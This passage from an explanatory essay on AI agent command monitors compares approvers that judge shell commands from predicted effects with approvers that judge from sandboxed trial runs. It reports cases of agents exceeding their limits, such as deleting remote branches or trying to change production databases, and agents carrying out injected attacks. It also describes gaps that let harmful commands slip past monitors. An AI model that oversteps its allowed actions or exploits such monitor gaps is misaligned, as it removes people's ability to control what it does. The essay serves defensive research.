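|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

The approver in the first row is much stricter than the deployed systems in the earlier table. It prevented much more harm but also blocked most of the harmless twins. Adding predictions prevented even more harm and left the false blocks unchanged. Replacing the predictions with observations removed nearly all the false blocks.

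The harm rates of 3.9% and 7.8% correspond to 4 and 8 of 102 tasks. Each version ran each task once, so this difference could easily be due to chance and doesn't show that prediction prevents more harm than observation. The difference in false blocks, 63 twins against 1, is far too large to be due to chance.

Both text-based versions blocked exactly 63 twins, but not the same numbers at each level of concealment:

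| Where the tool's code is | Twins | Blocked, conversation only | Blocked, predicted effects | Blocked, observed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 26 | 17 | 12 | 0 |
| Makefile | 26 | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Chain of scripts | 26 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Compiled program | 24 | 20 | 24 | 1 |

With predictions, the approver blocked every compiled twin. The predictor couldn't read these programs, so it couldn't show that they were harmless. Blocking compiled programs also prevented all harm from the compiled tools in the dangerous tasks, but it didn't require knowing what any particular program would do.

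Makefiles and chains show more clearly what prediction contributed. At these two levels, predictions reduced the number of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 14 of 52 to 3. False blocks among the 52 twins barely changed (26 and 27), so the approver didn't simply become stricter. The predictor read the files the command relied on and often found the harmful line.

### Why the false blocks remained

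Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. The approver needs only one credible sign of harm, such as a line that overwrites `src/app.js`, to stop a harmful command, but to allow a harmless one it has to be satisfied that nothing else will happen. A list of the files that changed during a run can settle this for local files. If a prediction mentions no damage, the approver can't tell whether the prediction is correct or the predictor missed something.

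Missing information explains the errors on compiled programs, but not those on scripts. Some scripts were only a few lines long and the predictor could read them in full, yet the approver still blocked 12 of the 26 harmless ones. When the researchers gave two models the complete code and the actual file changes, both judged every twin safe in every trial, so the twins were not inherently ambiguous.

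The study reports only the approver's decisions, so it is unclear whether the predictions were wrong or whether they were right and the approver didn't rely on them. A simple test could give the approver the true effects but label them as predictions. If it still blocked most twins, better simulation alone wouldn't solve the problem, and the approver's instructions or the way it handles uncertainty would have to change.

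The predictor was also the low-cost model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and stronger models now exist. A better one might describe a short script precisely enough for the approver to accept it. The 61.8% figure therefore applies only to this predictor and approver on these tasks.

### False blocks in a thousand commands

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 10 of them harmful, and false blocks are as common as they were for the twins. The approver would block about 612 of the 990 harmless commands when given predicted effects, and about 10 when given observed effects. Even if it caught all 10 harmful commands in both cases, only one block in 62 would be justified with predicted effects, compared with one in two with observed effects.

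If the harm rates also carried over to single commands, blocking based on predictions instead of observations would stop 0.4 more harmful commands and about 600 more harmless ones per thousand commands. After a false block, the agent may still finish the task another way, but Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At this rate, an agent would reach 20 blocks after about 32 commands.

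False blocks should be much rarer in real sessions, because each twin runs an unfamiliar tool that could do almost anything, while much of an agent's work consists of familiar commands such as listing files. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins and, in Anthropic's own test, 0.4% of ordinary tool calls, although the two tests used different classifier models. If the false-block rate for predicted effects also fell to a tenth, the approver would still block about 61 harmless commands in the example.

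Caper's low rate is uncertain too, because it is based on a single blocked twin. The 95% interval is 0.2% to 5.3%, or 2 to 52 false blocks among 990 harmless commands.

### What a prediction lacks

A command's effects can depend on facts that appear nowhere in its text or in the project's files. In an example from *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026), a deployment script deletes old build files, which it finds through an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to programs. The service that normally runs such scripts sets this variable to the project's folder, and the simulating model assumed that it was set. The variable was not set on the agent's machine, so the script would have deleted the contents of `/bin`, which holds basic system programs.

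Nobody in this example meant any harm, and the prediction would have been right on most machines that run such scripts. One harmless query for the variable's value would have corrected it. A predictor that can look up settings, file lists and installed versions should therefore do better than one that only reads code. But it first has to identify which facts matter, and terminal simulators still make many mistakes. Imgrund and colleagues also found that attackers can mislead monitors that rely on simulated results.

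Even complete knowledge of the machine wouldn't make a perfect predictor possible. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Deleting `src/` is such a property. Suppose a program runs a calculation and then deletes `src/`. It deletes the folder only if the calculation ends, so a perfect detector of deletions could also determine whether any calculation ends. Determining this is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for all programs.

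Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that is always right, but a monitor can still be useful if it is right about most commands and answers "unknown" for the rest. It can also block every command it can't show to be harmless, though it will then block some harmless ones. Narrower questions can be decidable. For example, we can determine whether a command deletes `src/` within 30 seconds, from one exact starting state and with fixed inputs, by running it for 30 seconds and checking. The theorem also doesn't explain the blocked twins, since their tools are short and always finish.

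### What a trial run misses

A trial run shows what a command did once, but a command whose behaviour depends on the date, random numbers or the machine may do something else the next time. Caper avoids part of this problem by keeping the result of the trial instead of running the command again, so the approver judges the run that takes effect. The problem returns when the code later runs elsewhere, such as on a company's server.

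Caper keeps the network off because it can't undo effects outside the container. As a result, a command that needs a response from a remote service fails, and Caper's report can't show what the command would have done with the response. Letting the container download from approved sites solves part of this problem, because the downloaded files are deleted with the container. But if a trial run sent an email or changed a remote database, Caper couldn't undo it.

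*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) lets some network requests through under a formal policy. It also runs each command in an isolated layer, and it holds outgoing requests until the policy permits everything the command has done so far. It tracks where sensitive data has gone. For instance, an agent may upload `report.txt`, but not after copying a confidential customer list into it, even though the upload command is the same. To be safe, Tether treats any file a program writes as possibly containing data from files the program read earlier.

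Tether stopped every attack within its scope on two benchmarks and raised false alarms in 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. Sistla and colleagues exclude attacks that act through databases or programs already running in the background, because Tether can't track these in detail. They also exclude attacks that break no rule about data or access and are harmful only because of what they mean.

A trial run can also miss delayed harm. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed rules to an agent's system calls in 50 runs, 25 of which had an attack in the agent's instructions. The agent carried out the attack in 18 runs. The rules detected 14 of these and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs. All four misses were the same attack, a change to the project's Git settings that would do harm only if the agent later uploaded its code. The agent never uploaded it, and changes inside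 the project are normally allowed.

The system calls that made that change were available, but no rule flagged them as a sign of future harm. Caper's approver might do better because its instructions cover delayed effects, though it would still have to predict what the new setting would do.

Finally, interpreting a trial run's results is easier than simulating the command, but the approver can still get it wrong. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, seeing the observed effects reduced its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9% of the twins. But a third of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, up from 25.5% when the weaker model had only the conversation. Removing the changed lines from the report also raised harm for the stronger approver, from 7.8% to 13.7%. The extra failures all came from overwritten files, where the report could show only that a file's size had changed.

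### Where prediction is still useful

Prediction matters most for actions that nobody can try out safely. In Anthropic's internal records, agents have deleted branches on a remote server, attempted to change a production database and tried to stop processes across about two thousand computing units. A local trial can show that a command tries to reach such a system, but not how the system will respond. A monitor has to predict the consequences, ideally after checking the system's current state with read-only queries. For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves.

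Prediction can also cover inputs that the trial didn't use. If a script deletes old files only on the first day of the month, a trial on the tenth will probably show nothing. A model reading the script can look for the conditions that trigger the deletion. In the study by Hasanov and colleagues, models could often find an input that reached a particular branch even when they couldn't list every line that an ordinary run executed. The monitor could then repeat the trial with the date set to the first of the month to check the prediction.

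For most shell commands, saving time is a weaker argument for prediction. On SABER, Caper's sandbox added about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, while the approver typically took about three seconds to decide, with or without the report. But for a machine-learning run that takes hours, a trial delays the decision until the run has finished, and if the approver then blocks the command, all of that work is wasted.

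For ordinary local commands, a monitor could use predictions to choose which ones need a trial, much as auto mode's first stage chooses which actions need closer review. A false alarm would then delay a harmless command by a few seconds instead of blocking it. But a harmful command wrongly predicted to be safe would skip the trial, so the monitor should send programs it can't read to the sandbox by default. No study here has tested this combination, and since trials take only seconds, it may be simpler to run every local command in the sandbox first.
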